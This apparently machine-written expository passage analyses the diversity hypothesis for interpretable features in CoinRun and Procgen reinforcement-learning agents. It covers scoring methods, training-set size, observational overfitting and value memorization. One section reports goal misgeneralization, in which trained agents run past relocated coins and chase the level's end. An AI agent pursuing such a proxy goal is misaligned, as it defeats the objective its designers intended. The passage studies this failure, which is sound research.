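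Hilton and colleagues suggest that CoinRun does not require much visual ability, even with varied sprites, so a network can rely on small configurations of pixels. These shortcuts work on images from the game, which would explain why such images remained useful for naming features. But an image of 64 by 64 pixels in three color channels consists of 12,288 numbers, and almost all possible combinations of them look nothing like CoinRun. Optimizing an image can produce these unfamiliar combinations, to which the shortcuts respond unpredictably.

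The researchers draw two possible refinements from this. The first is that uniformity at a low level of abstraction may undermine the method at every level. To adjust the pixels for a feature in layer 2b, the calculation has to pass back through the first two layers. If those layers contain memorized color configurations, the image will reflect their quirks, even when the feature detects coins well. A feature could therefore be interpretable even if this particular method fails to show it.

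The second refinement is that diversity may have to be judged against what the task requires. Varied sprites count for little if the agent can ignore most of the variation. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment that fits this idea, in which agents were trained to reach a red target with simulated robot arms. For some agents, the colors and textures of everything except the target changed at every timestep. Since the table could also turn red, detecting red alone was not a reliable way for these agents to find the target.

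With the random colors, visualizations of the first layer looked more like edges, and those of the second layer resembled the red target on a blue-green surround. Without them, the patterns were simpler and more colorful. So visual variety can improve these visualizations, at least in a network with only two convolutional layers. Visualizations of the value and the actions were largely uninterpretable in both cases.

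The second refinement makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to refute. Whenever added diversity fails to produce interpretable features, a defender can reply that the task did not demand them. That reply can be tested only if the demand can be measured independently. For example, one could train an agent that sees only tiny patches of the image and cannot combine them into shapes. If it plays as well as agents without this restriction, the game does not require shape recognition.

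### Terms that lack a measure

The same difficulty affects the main terms of the hypothesis. If "diverse enough" just means "diverse enough for interpretable features to appear", the hypothesis is true by definition. Hilton and colleagues ask whether generalization metrics could predict how much diversity is needed, but they do not propose a threshold.

The obvious measure of diversity is a count, such as the number of training levels. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted tasks. They trained small networks on between 1 and 16 tasks about whole numbers and tested how well a linear readout could recover the answers to tasks outside the training set. For transformers, the kind of network behind language models, the share of variation the readout explained rose from 0.200 with one task to 0.371 with sixteen. A simpler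 type of network showed no such trend. Even where a linear readout can recover information, a person may not recognize it in a feature.

Their experiments show two problems with measuring diversity by counting tasks. All the networks trained for the same number of steps, so a network with more tasks saw fewer examples of each. Changing the number of CoinRun levels has a similar side effect, because with fewer levels the agent repeats each one more often. The choice of tasks also matters. After training on eight tasks, a transformer learned to give the preceding number from only twenty examples with 72% accuracy, compared with 0.27% after training on four. But the eight tasks included giving the next number, and without that task accuracy fell to 17%. With sixteen tasks it was 21%, so more variety did not reliably help.

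A measure of how much the training situations differ might do better. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) defines a diversity parameter, γ, for the environments that supply the data. In synthetic tests, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the accuracy of feature selection from 20% to 100%, while using ten times as many samples increased it from 70% to 100%. The two comparisons started from different points, so the sizes of the gains are weak evidence about which change has more effect. The distinction between diversity and amount of data is still useful for CoinRun, where a thousand extra levels from the same generator add layouts but no new kinds of object or rule.

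Some experiments find something like a threshold. In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026), a network needed about 20 training tasks to reach its best performance. That number comes from one design and one family of tasks, and nobody knows how to convert it into a number of game levels.

Whether a feature is interpretable is no easier to measure. In one approach, used in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), many people looked at the 20 image patches that most strongly activated a unit and reported whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. Researchers can use the answers to compare networks numerically. But the method covers only the strongest examples, so the CoinRun feature that was mostly about platforms would probably have passed as a buzzsaw detector. It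 also doesn't test how the unit affects the output.

A feature may also have more than one good description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could search it exhaustively. They found many different parts of the network that could each do the whole computation, and several incompatible accounts of what the units in a given part meant. Two researchers could therefore agree that a feature is interpretable but disagree about what it represents.

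Agreement between networks is easier to measure than agreement between people. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports that networks that differed only in their random starting weights developed more similar activations when they trained on more tasks. One would expect this if diversity pushes networks toward the real structure of a problem and away from accidental solutions. But similar activations do not show that features are interpretable, because two networks can share a feature that nobody understands.

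"Level of abstraction" has no measure. Layers are only a rough stand-in, since the object features were spread over several layers in the CoinRun network with twelve layers. Hilton and colleagues point out that even saying CoinRun lacks diversity in its visuals and rules requires a comparison. One would have to define a wider class of games and ask how much of its variety CoinRun contains.

### Predictions that could fail

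Even with these loose terms, an experiment could contradict the hypothesis. One could reverse what varies in CoinRun by using a few fixed layouts and changing gravity, jump height and enemy behavior from level to level. The agent sees only one image at a time, so the game would have to display these settings, much as it displays velocity. The hypothesis predicts interpretable features for the rules in the late layers and less interpretable object features in layer 2b. If depth is the explanation instead, layer 2b should remain the easiest to interpret.

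Another experiment could force agents to handle visual variety by making dangerous and harmless objects differ only in shape, with colors and textures drawn at random. An agent that handled new sprites well would have to recognize shapes somehow, so its early layers should contain features for edges and outlines. If the early layers of many such agents still detected obscure color configurations instead, that would be evidence against the "if" half of the hypothesis, and the second refinement could not explain the result.

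It would also help to separate diversity from generalization. A change in the training method might let an agent trained on only a few hundred levels do well on unseen ones. If that agent's features were interpretable, the "only if" part of the hypothesis would be wrong as worded, because generalization would have been enough without diversity. If its features were not interpretable, generalization could not be the whole connection between diversity and interpretable features.

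## What happened when the agent was trained on fewer levels?

Hilton and colleagues tested the diversity hypothesis by training agents on fixed sets of levels in seven sizes, from 100 to 100,000, and scoring each agent's features. The features of agents trained on 10,000 levels or more scored far higher than those of agents trained on 1,000 or fewer.

### The 100-level agent

As the agent trained on 100 levels moved through a level, its value function rose smoothly. Hilton's team took this as a sign that the agent had memorized how many timesteps remained. The features that produced the rise responded to background objects, which don't affect play.

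For this agent, simply counting down the time left in the level is close to the best possible value function. The two agents trained on 100 levels failed only 3 or 4 of every 10,000 attempts at those levels, so a buzzsaw coming into view barely lowered their chance of success. The value therefore depends almost entirely on the discount for delay, and should grow by about 0.1% with each timestep.

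To produce that curve, the network has to estimate how far the agent is through a familiar level. Scenery that appears in only one place is a good cue. In an unfamiliar level this doesn't help, because nothing on the screen shows how far away the coin is until the end of the level comes into view.

### Scoring the features

Hilton's team trained two models for each size of training set, 14 in all, and extracted eight features from each. Two researchers then scored every model independently, without seeing how many levels it had trained on. They judged whether each feature focused consistently on the same objects and whether its attributions to the value function made sense. Background objects, for example, should not be relevant to the value. The team also tested each model on 10,000 levels sampled from its training set and 10,000 unseen ones.

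All figures in the table are percentages. The success rates are averages over the two models. The next four columns give the share of features that each researcher (R1 or R2) judged interpretable in each model, and the last column gives the mean of those four shares.

| Training levels | Success, training levels | Success, unseen levels | Model 1, R1 | Model 1, R2 | Model 2, R1 | Model 2, R2 | Mean score |
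|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97 | 63.0 | 52.5 | 8.75 | 15 | 3.75 | 20 |
| 300 | 99.84 | 67.3 | 22.5 | 8.75 | 13.75 | 6.25 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 99.69 | 74.2 | 11.25 | 10 | 15 | 21.25 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 99.56 | 90.1 | 45 | 26.25 | 23.75 | 45 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 99.43 | 97.5 | 90 | 56.25 | 53.75 | 72.5 | 68 |
| 30,000 | 99.53 | 98.8 | 75 | 90 | 90 | 83.75 | 85 |
| 100,000 | 99.47 | 99.3 | 91.25 | 70 | 96.25 | 77.5 | 84 |

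The researchers must have given partial credit or judged each feature several times. A single yes-or-no verdict on each of the eight features would give only multiples of 12.5%, but the table contains scores such as 8.75% and 52.5%. Every score is a multiple of 1.25%, a tenth of one feature's share. A score of 20% therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of the features were fully interpretable and the rest were not.

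### The shape of the curve

All 14 models completed more than 99% of their training levels, so the low scores did not come from agents that had failed to learn the game. If anything, the agents with the least interpretable features did slightly better on their own training levels.

Interpretability and generalization both rose overall as the number of training levels increased, but not in proportion. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, success on unseen levels rose from 63% to 74%, while the mean interpretability score fell from 20% to 14%. Between 10,000 and 30,000 levels, success rose by just over one percentage point, while the interpretability score rose by 17 points.

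Some of this mismatch comes from measuring success instead of failure. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, the failure rate on unseen levels fell by less than a third, from 37% to 26%. Between 1,000 and 10,000 levels, it fell tenfold, to 2.5%, and interpretability rose most over the same range. The failure rate then halved between 10,000 and 30,000 levels, while the interpretability score was still rising. So interpretability followed the failure rate fairly closely in the middle of the range, but not at either end.

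The performance of the agents trained on 1,000 levels does not fit well with the idea that generalization brings interpretable features. They completed about three quarters of the levels they had never seen, so much of what they learned carried over. Yet neither researcher gave either of these models an interpretability score above 21.25%. The agents' general skills may have depended on features that people could not interpret. They may also have depended on interpretable features outside the eight that the researchers examined, which were only those that mattered most to the value function in one layer.

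### How far the two researchers agreed

The two researchers, R1 and R2, scored one 100-level model at 52.5% and 8.75%. Without the higher score, the mean for 100 levels would be 9% instead of 20%, and the first three means would rise slightly, from 9% to 13% to 14%. Averaged over the two models, R1's scores fell from 34% at 100 levels to 13% at 1,000, while R2's rose from 6% to 16%. It is therefore unclear from these data whether interpretability was flat at first or rose a little.

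R1 and R2 agreed much better about the large change. From 1,000 to 30,000 levels, R1's average rose from 13% to 83% and R2's from 16% to 87%. All twelve scores for models with 10,000 levels or more are higher than all twelve for models with 1,000 or fewer, though the single 52.5% score makes the gap between the two groups small.

When two models had been trained on the same number of levels, the researchers agreed on which was more interpretable in only four of seven cases, about what chance would produce. The models in each pair may have been about equally interpretable, but the same pattern would appear if the researchers had partly guessed the number of levels and scored accordingly.

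Hilton's team admit that the researchers could have guessed when a model was trained on few levels, because they could see graphs of its value function. A very smooth graph suggests that a model has memorized a small number of levels. Someone who expected few levels to produce poor features might then have scored an ambiguous feature more harshly.

The team also found the scoring tedious and stopped once they thought the trend was clear. This introduces a bias, because further scores might have weakened the trend. The bias is unlikely to explain a difference of about 70 percentage points, but it could easily affect details such as the dip at 300 levels. Hilton's team call the results "primarily illustrative". They think the results support the hypothesis, but still consider it "highly unproven".

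### Overfitting inside the score

The rule about background objects creates a more basic problem, because attention to the background can itself be a sign of overfitting. The interpretability score therefore partly measures overfitting, which the researchers wanted to compare it with.

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving forward. Maps of the image regions that influenced an agent highlighted the timer and background objects such as clouds, which change as the agent advances and so indicate its progress. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the same reward in training. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130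 to 1,250 with another. Relying on an irrelevant part of the screen had evidently made the agents worse at new levels.

Suppose a CoinRun agent has a feature for one patch of background that always appears 120 timesteps before the coin in a certain training level. The feature raises the value to about 0.89, which is correct for that distance. A person could describe when the feature is active and what it does, so it would be interpretable in the ordinary sense. But it would get a lower interpretability score because the background isn't supposed to matter. An agent with many such features would score low and also do badly on unseen levels. Interpretability scores and performance on unseen levels would then be correlated even if people could describe every feature in every agent.

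One argument for the rule is that a description of a feature is more useful if it helps predict what the agent will do in a new level, and a memorized patch of background doesn't help with that. But if "interpretable" partly means "general", then interpretable features accompany generalization partly by definition.

This objection applies less to consistency of focus, because a feature could respond to the same patch of background every time and still meet that criterion. The published scores combine the two criteria, so they don't show how much of the rise would remain if features were judged on consistency alone.

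### Value, policy and the number of levels

The researchers judged features only by their effect on the value function. This may have made agents trained on few levels look less interpretable than they were. An exact countdown improves the estimate of future reward but helps little in deciding when to jump over a buzzsaw. Training the value function therefore makes the network more likely to memorize. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that, in experiments on Procgen games, agents trained on fewer levels predicted value more accurately and generalized worse.

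Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Procgen agents with either a mostly shared network for the policy and value function or a separate network for each, and measured how much information the activations carry about which training level the agent is in. Using separate networks increased this information by 35% in the value network and reduced it by 20% in the policy network.

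The policy and value function of the CoinRun agent share every layer except the last. If the same division of labor exists within that shared network, the features that most affect the value could be the most heavily memorized ones. Other features in the same 100-level agent might detect buzzsaws quite generally and guide its jumps. Attributions to the action probabilities would help find them, as would repeating the deletion test on the 100-level agent. Hilton's team ran that test only on their original agent.

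A larger training set contains more levels and a wider range of layouts, and the agent sees each level less often. The hypothesis is about the range of situations, but any of these differences could have discouraged memorization.

### A cleaner replication

A better experiment would keep the number of levels the same and change how much they differ. It is possible to change only the appearance of CoinRun levels. *Network Randomization* (2019) trained agents on a single level and tested them on versions with a different style of background. Some agents could be trained on 100 layouts, each in 100 visual styles, and others on 10,000 layouts in a single style. Both groups would have 10,000 distinct levels and could play each equally often. The diversity hypothesis predicts interpretable object features mainly in the agents with 10,000 layouts. If both groups had them, the number of distinct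 levels might matter more than variety in the layout.

Robotics researchers already take similar precautions. In *Rethinking Camera Choice* (2026), robots learned a coffee-making task from the same 500 demonstrations spread over more or fewer scenes, so any benefit from extra scenes could not come from extra data. The paper's 32 simulated textures fell into only eight groups of similar ones, which shows that a count of scenes can exaggerate variety. CoinRun levels would need the same kind of check, since different seeds can produce similar layouts.

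A replication should also use several training sets of each size, in case one is unusual. Cobbe and colleagues' code has a setting that selects a different set of the same size. Their experiments suggest that the choice of set has little effect on success. Across five runs, each trained on a different set of 100 levels, success on unseen levels averaged 66.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. Features may vary more than success does, but two models per size are too few to tell.

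Cobbe and colleagues also improved generalization to unseen levels while keeping the training set fixed at 500 levels. They did this by penalizing large weights, by covering random parts of each image with colored rectangles, and by occasionally replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one. Adding randomness to the actions helped most. Researchers could use agents trained in these ways to test the effect of generalization separately from that of diversity.

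The scoring could be redone without training new models, because Hilton's team published the weights of the models trained on different numbers of levels, along with the displays that the researchers scored. New raters who had never heard of the hypothesis could judge the same features in random order, with the value graphs hidden. They could also rate consistency separately from whether the attributions make sense.

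Such a study should report how well its raters agree, because agreement varies widely. *From Input to Output* (2026) had two people judge explanations of 40 features without seeing each other's ratings or the automatic scores. They agreed on whether an explanation was plausible in 92.5% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.83. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine people made 315 evaluations of explanations on seven qualities, including comprehensibility and faithfulness. A comparable measure averaged about 0.02, barely above chance, although the ratings were within one point of each other 78% of the time. The study attributes the low figure to raters with different expertise using the scale in systematically different ways.

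Even raters who agree may overestimate how useful a description is. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a language model learning to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. Three experts rated 54 hypotheses about how the model's behavior changed during training, judging whether they could easily and unambiguously apply each one to new examples. They saw the hypotheses in random order and didn't know which method had produced each one. In a second study, 32 volunteers judged which of two short extracts came from later in training, with or without a hypothesis. A hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points. Another, about switching to foreign languages, lowered it by 28 points, partly because some of the extracts contained no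 example of the behavior.

A similar test for CoinRun could show people a feature's label and some new images from the game, then ask them to predict where the feature is active and whether it raises or lowers the value. A memorized background feature would count as interpretable if people could use its label to predict correctly. Testing them separately on training levels and unseen levels would show whether the label also works in new levels.

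Some of the measurement can be done without raters. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compare the features of image models with concepts that people have already marked in the images, then check the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. CoinRun suits this approach because the game's program tracks every object's position, and Hilton's team had already made a version with invisible buzzsaws. Researchers could measure how closely each feature follows each kind of object, then remove the object and see whether the activation disappears. They would have to include pieces of background among the objects, or the new measure would have the same bias against memorized features as the old one.

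## How much variety does an agent need before it generalizes?

In CoinRun, an agent needs between about 4,000 and 16,000 training levels, depending on its network, before it plays unseen levels almost as well as familiar ones. In some other games, agents need many more. But an agent that does this has not necessarily learned the intended task. If the coin was always in the same place during training, the agent may run past it when it is somewhere else.

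### Counting levels

Cobbe and colleagues measured the effect of training set size when they introduced CoinRun in 2018. They trained each agent for 256 million timesteps, either on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply. They did this five times with fresh training sets, using two networks. The smaller has three convolutional layers and comes from earlier work on Atari games, and the deeper is the IMPALA design that Hilton's team later adapted. The table gives the average percentage of levels completed for all but one of the training set sizes.

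| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
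| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the deeper network did no better on unseen levels than the small one. With 4,000, its generalization gap was under two percentage points, while the small network needed 16,000 levels to get that close. The small network's gap narrowed partly because its success on its training levels fell by about ten points, so the narrower gap overstates its improvement on unseen levels.

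An even larger version of the IMPALA network generalized better from 500 levels, though Cobbe and colleagues saw diminishing returns beyond that size. A network with more room to memorize therefore doesn't necessarily memorize more. The five-layer network that Hilton's team used did about as well on unseen levels as the small network when trained on 1,000 levels, but as well as the deeper one when trained on 10,000.

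Regularization, which discourages a network from fitting the details of its training data, also changes how many levels are enough. Besides the measures above, Cobbe and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random units during training, and batch normalization, which rescales activations using averages over a batch of examples. Both helped agents trained on 500 levels, but combining batch normalization with a penalty on large weights and randomly colored rectangles was only slightly better than the best of the three alone. Cobbe and colleagues think these methods may all address similar causes of overfitting.

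Cobbe and colleagues also ran the experiment on randomly generated mazes, where the agent sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it and has 500 timesteps to find the goal. With 16,000 training mazes, it solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of unseen ones. The gap between training and unseen mazes closed only at about 128,000 training mazes. The mazes look much simpler than CoinRun levels, so visual complexity evidently does not determine how many levels an agent needs. Unlike the CoinRun agents, the maze agents needed memory to explore well, which Cobbe and colleagues suggest makes generalization harder.

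### Sixteen games

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each of the 16 games in the Procgen suite, for 200 million timesteps. In almost all the games, agents overfitted strongly to small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

In many games, adding levels beyond a certain number also improved scores on the training levels, even though a larger set is harder to memorize. In an earlier variant of CoinRun with coins scattered over many platforms, the average training score fell from 14.0 to 10.4 as Cobbe and colleagues increased the training set from 100 to 1,600 levels, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. The score on unseen levels rose from 2.2 with the smallest set to 15.9 with unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the improvement in training scores to the many easy levels in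 a large set, on which the agent can learn skills it needs for the hard ones.

At the opposite extreme, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a single difficult level in each of eight Procgen games. Every agent scored zero, because random play almost never reached a reward it could learn from.

They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. Each attempt started at the first level, and the agent moved to the next level whenever it succeeded, which roughly imitates training on Atari games. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked on other levels. This fits Olah's observation that Atari agents seemed to lack meaningful features, but nobody examined the features of these agents.

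The number of levels is a poor way to compare the games, because each game varies different things. Maze varies its layout and its size, from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25. BigFish varies when and where fish appear. BossFight varies the boss's health and the order of its attacks. Plunder varies which types of ship are friendly and which are hostile, and a picture in the corner shows the color of the enemy ships. The right response to a ship can therefore change from one level to the next.

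BossFight and Plunder vary something closer to the rules of the game, which CoinRun keeps fixed. If the diversity hypothesis is right, agents trained on these two games should be more likely to develop interpretable features for those rules than agents trained on CoinRun. The published curves only show scores, so they can't be used to test this.

Larger networks also helped across the suite. Doubling or quadrupling the number of channels in the IMPALA network improved learning speed and performance on unseen levels. The small Atari network almost completely failed to train.

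### What the scores mean

An agent can complete many CoinRun levels without learning much. To find a lower limit for each game's score, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents that could not see the screen. In CoinRun, that limit was 5 points. The coin is worth 10, so these agents got it in about half the levels.

Hilton's 1,000-level agents completed 74% of unseen levels. If blind play completes about 50%, these agents were only about halfway between blind play and a perfect score. The comparison is rough, because Hilton's team used the original game and the blind agents played the Procgen version. Still, it makes the low interpretability scores of the 1,000-level agents less surprising.

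In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) proposes always comparing an agent with one that presses buttons at random on the same levels. Keshari trained agents on 200 easy levels of eight Procgen games for only 8 million timesteps. On unseen CoinRun levels, the trained agents scored 5.72, compared with 3.28 for random play.

In Heist, a maze game with keys and locks, the trained agents scored 2.88 on unseen levels, no better than random play at 3.15. A small gap between training and unseen levels would not be evidence of generalization here, because the agents had hardly learned to play. After 25 million timesteps, they scored 6.94 on the 200 training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play, but their score on unseen levels had not changed.

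The result also depends on how the agent picks its actions. Hilton's agent, like most Procgen agents, samples its actions at random from its policy, but an agent can also always take the most probable one. In Miner, a digging game, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 points on unseen levels when they sampled their actions. The same agents scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, which is below the 1.17 for random play. In CoinRun, the score dropped from 5.72 to 3.57. The scores may drop because an agent with no randomness can get stuck repeating a move that doesn't work. Keshari examined the published code of twelve earlier Procgen projects and found that nine sampled actions in tests without setting this explicitly.

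Newer methods improve generalization without adding levels. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) describes a penalty that pushes the policy network toward simpler functions. Agents trained with it on 500 hard levels scored higher on unseen levels in Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot, and learned faster in Jumper. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) reports that policies that discard part of the information they receive improve significantly on Procgen games. The variety an agent needs therefore depends on the training method as well as the game.

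### Background cues

A level can be memorized in more than one way, and the scenery is an especially easy one to use. Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting, meaning that an agent relies on parts of the image that have nothing to do with how the game works. The timer and clouds in their *Sonic* experiment are examples. They describe what the agent sees in level θ as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

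where s is the state of the game, such as the positions of the agent and enemies. The function f produces what looks the same in every level, g_θ produces what is particular to this level, and h combines the two into an image. An agent that uses only the output of f will do equally well whatever the background looks like.

A simplified example shows why training on one level does not favor an agent that generalizes. Suppose the correct action is a number s. The agent sees s and a background cue equal to cs, where c differs between levels. Its policy outputs w₁s + w₂cs, so it acts correctly when w₁ + cw₂ = 1.

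In a single training level with c = 2, the weights (1, 0) work, but so do (0, 0.5) and infinitely many other pairs. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to its input, so starting from zero it arrives at (0.2, 0.4), which relies mostly on the background. In a new level with c = −1, these weights give 0.2s − 0.4s = −0.2s, so the agent does the opposite of what it should. If the agent also trains on this level, only (1, 0) works in both, so it has to ignore the background.

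Real images contain many background cues, so two levels are not enough to rule them all out. Song and colleagues studied a larger version of this problem, with 100 useful dimensions and 1,000 specific to a level. When they varied that second number, the generalization gap grew roughly with its square root. Adding linear layers to the network reduced the gap, even though they did not let it represent any new policy.

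They measured memorization alone by showing networks only the level-specific part of the image. In one such test, the small Atari network could memorize 30 levels but not 50. The IMPALA network could memorize 2 but not 5, and a larger IMPALA network could not memorize even 2. This may help explain why deeper networks generalized better in CoinRun. But these limits don't carry over to real games, since the IMPALA network completed 99% of the 500 levels Cobbe and colleagues trained it on.

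A good network design cannot make up for a very small training set. Song and colleagues trained 16 networks, most of them designed to classify photographs, on 100 CoinRun levels. All of them scored at least 9 out of 10 on those levels, but only between 2.5 and 6.5 on unseen levels.

### Policy and value function

Memorizing levels can help the value function even when it doesn't help the policy. Garcin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. A level is a particular series of parts, and accepting a defective part ends the level. The policy only has to distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject. The value also depends on how many parts are left, which differs from level to level, much as the value in CoinRun depends on how far away the coin is.

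If the policy also uses information about which level it is in, it can go wrong in new levels. For example, it might learn that three objects on the line mean level 1, and that the triangle in level 1 is defective. But a policy can't always avoid carrying some information about the level. If some levels have more defective parts than others, even the decision to accept or reject a part is some evidence of which level it is.

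Garcin and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the generalization gap in terms of how much the policy's activations reveal about the level:

gap ≤ √(2D²I / n)

Here n is the number of training levels and D is a constant at least twice as large as any possible value. I is the mutual information between the activations and the level's identity, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the activations contain no information about the level, I is zero and there is no gap. If the level can be identified from them with certainty, I is ln n.

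With a coin worth 1, D can be 2. An agent whose activations always identify the level could then have a gap of at most about 0.61 with 100 training levels, 0.32 with 500, and 0.09 with 10,000. The actual gaps in CoinRun were about 0.33 with 100 levels and 0.19 with 500 for Cobbe's deeper network, and 0.02 with 10,000 for Hilton's network. The limit is too loose to predict these gaps, but it shows that they can be reduced either by adding levels or by removing information about the level from the policy.

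The measurements described earlier showed that giving the policy and the value function separate networks does the second. In Garcin and colleagues' tests, separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

Learning about value does not always harm the policy. Phasic Policy Gradient, a variant of PPO, deliberately trains the policy's layers to predict value, using much larger and more varied batches of experience, and it generalizes better than PPO. When Garcin and colleagues varied the size of these batches, performance improved only with large, varied ones. Extra training updates mainly increased the network's information about individual levels. The benefit seems to depend on whether the network learns things about value that hold across levels.

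The policy and value networks influence each other even when they are separate. The separate policy network contained 37% more information about value than a shared one, although it was not trained to predict value directly. Garcin and colleagues traced this to the agent's experience. PPO uses the value function to judge which actions turned out well, and this led the agent to situations that contained more information about value. The share of this information extracted by the policy network did not change significantly.

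### A coin that never moved

All these tests use unseen levels from the same program as the training levels, so they can't reveal problems with anything the program keeps constant, such as the coin's position in CoinRun.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained on 100,000 levels of the Procgen version of CoinRun for 200 million timesteps. When coins were put in random places, these agents ran past them but still avoided enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

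An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. Langosco's team calculated how often their agents would pass through the coin's position if the coin were invisible. The agents reached the visible coin slightly more often than this, which could mean that it attracted them a little. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, casts doubt on this interpretation. Its trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a simple program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The difference could come entirely from the trained agent being better at surviving.

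A little variation in the coin's position during training largely fixed the problem, which 100,000 different layouts had not done. When Langosco's team placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents went past it far less often. One reader of an early write-up pointed out that the failure rate had fallen to about a third. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent also went for coins anywhere else in the level.

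Agents sometimes need more variety than this. Langosco's team ran a similar experiment in Maze, where the goal is a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The team then trained agents with the cheese placed at varying positions within a region around the corner. Performance on fully random positions improved as the region grew, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

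Apparently, the CoinRun policy had learned to move right, while its value function had learned to assign the end wall a high value. In 950 images from various stages of a level, the value was much higher near the end, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco's team made the wall permeable, the value was highest just before the agent reached it, so an agent following its value function should have stayed there. Instead, the agent passed through in all 114 cases where it got that far.

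These results seem to conflict with the coin feature that Hilton's team found, which usually raised the value. Members of Langosco's team looked for the main features of Hilton's published agent in the altered levels. Several features responded to coins together with other things, such as buzzsaws or colored ground, but none seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings.

Hilton also pointed out that this comparison leaves two explanations open. The early layers might respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, which would mean the feature was never a general coin detector. Or they might respond as before while the later layers give that response less weight, which would mean the feature was a general coin detector but the agent valued coins only together with other signs that the level was ending. Hilton thought both were probably happening.

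Researchers could use Langosco's mixed training sets to test the diversity hypothesis further, by comparing agents trained with coins in varied places to agents trained on the same layouts with the coin always at the end. If the hypothesis is right, the agents trained with varied coin positions should tend to have a coin feature that works regardless of what surrounds the coin.

### Networks that predict the reward

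Filan's reward-predicting networks had a low test error but no accurate measure of the distance between the agent and the coin. They may be a counterexample to the "if" half of the hypothesis, depending on how varied their training data were.

A trained agent produced the 9,925 plays in the data, but Filan's description does not give the number of distinct levels. If the agent had an unlimited supply of levels, nearly every play was on a new one, and the number of levels is close to the 10,000 at which Hilton's agents began to score well on interpretability. If it played a fixed set, there may have been far fewer. So the layouts may have been varied enough, but not by a wide margin.

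The rewarded moments varied much less. The agent got the coin in 93.6% of plays, so there were about 9,300 of these moments, less than 1% of the data.

The low test error is also weaker evidence of generalization than it seems. Filan kept 100,019 of the 1,000,192 image pairs for testing, which is a tenth to the nearest pair. This suggests the data was split by image pair and not by whole play. If the split was also random, most test pairs came from plays that the network had partly seen in training.

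The networks made large errors outside the original data. When Filan edited rewarded images to move the agent and coin further left, one network's average prediction fell from 9.7 to 6.0. The average prediction of a second network, which had trained for longer, fell from 9.7 to 7.6. When the two images in a pair consisted of different random pixels, the first network predicted an average reward of 7.3 and the second predicted 40.1, although no real reward is higher than 10. The second network had the lower error on test data, so test error was a poor guide to how well the networks had learned the rule.

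Filan's distance measurements are less informative, because the method could easily have missed the kind of feature that Hilton's team found. The networks had five convolutional layers with 3 by 3 windows and no pooling, so each unit in the last one depended on a patch of only 11 by 11 pixels. No unit could compare the positions of an agent and a coin too far apart to fit in that patch. Before estimating the distance, Filan also averaged each channel over the whole image, which removes most of the information about where the channel was active. A channel that marked the coin's position perfectly would have had almost the same average wherever the coin was.

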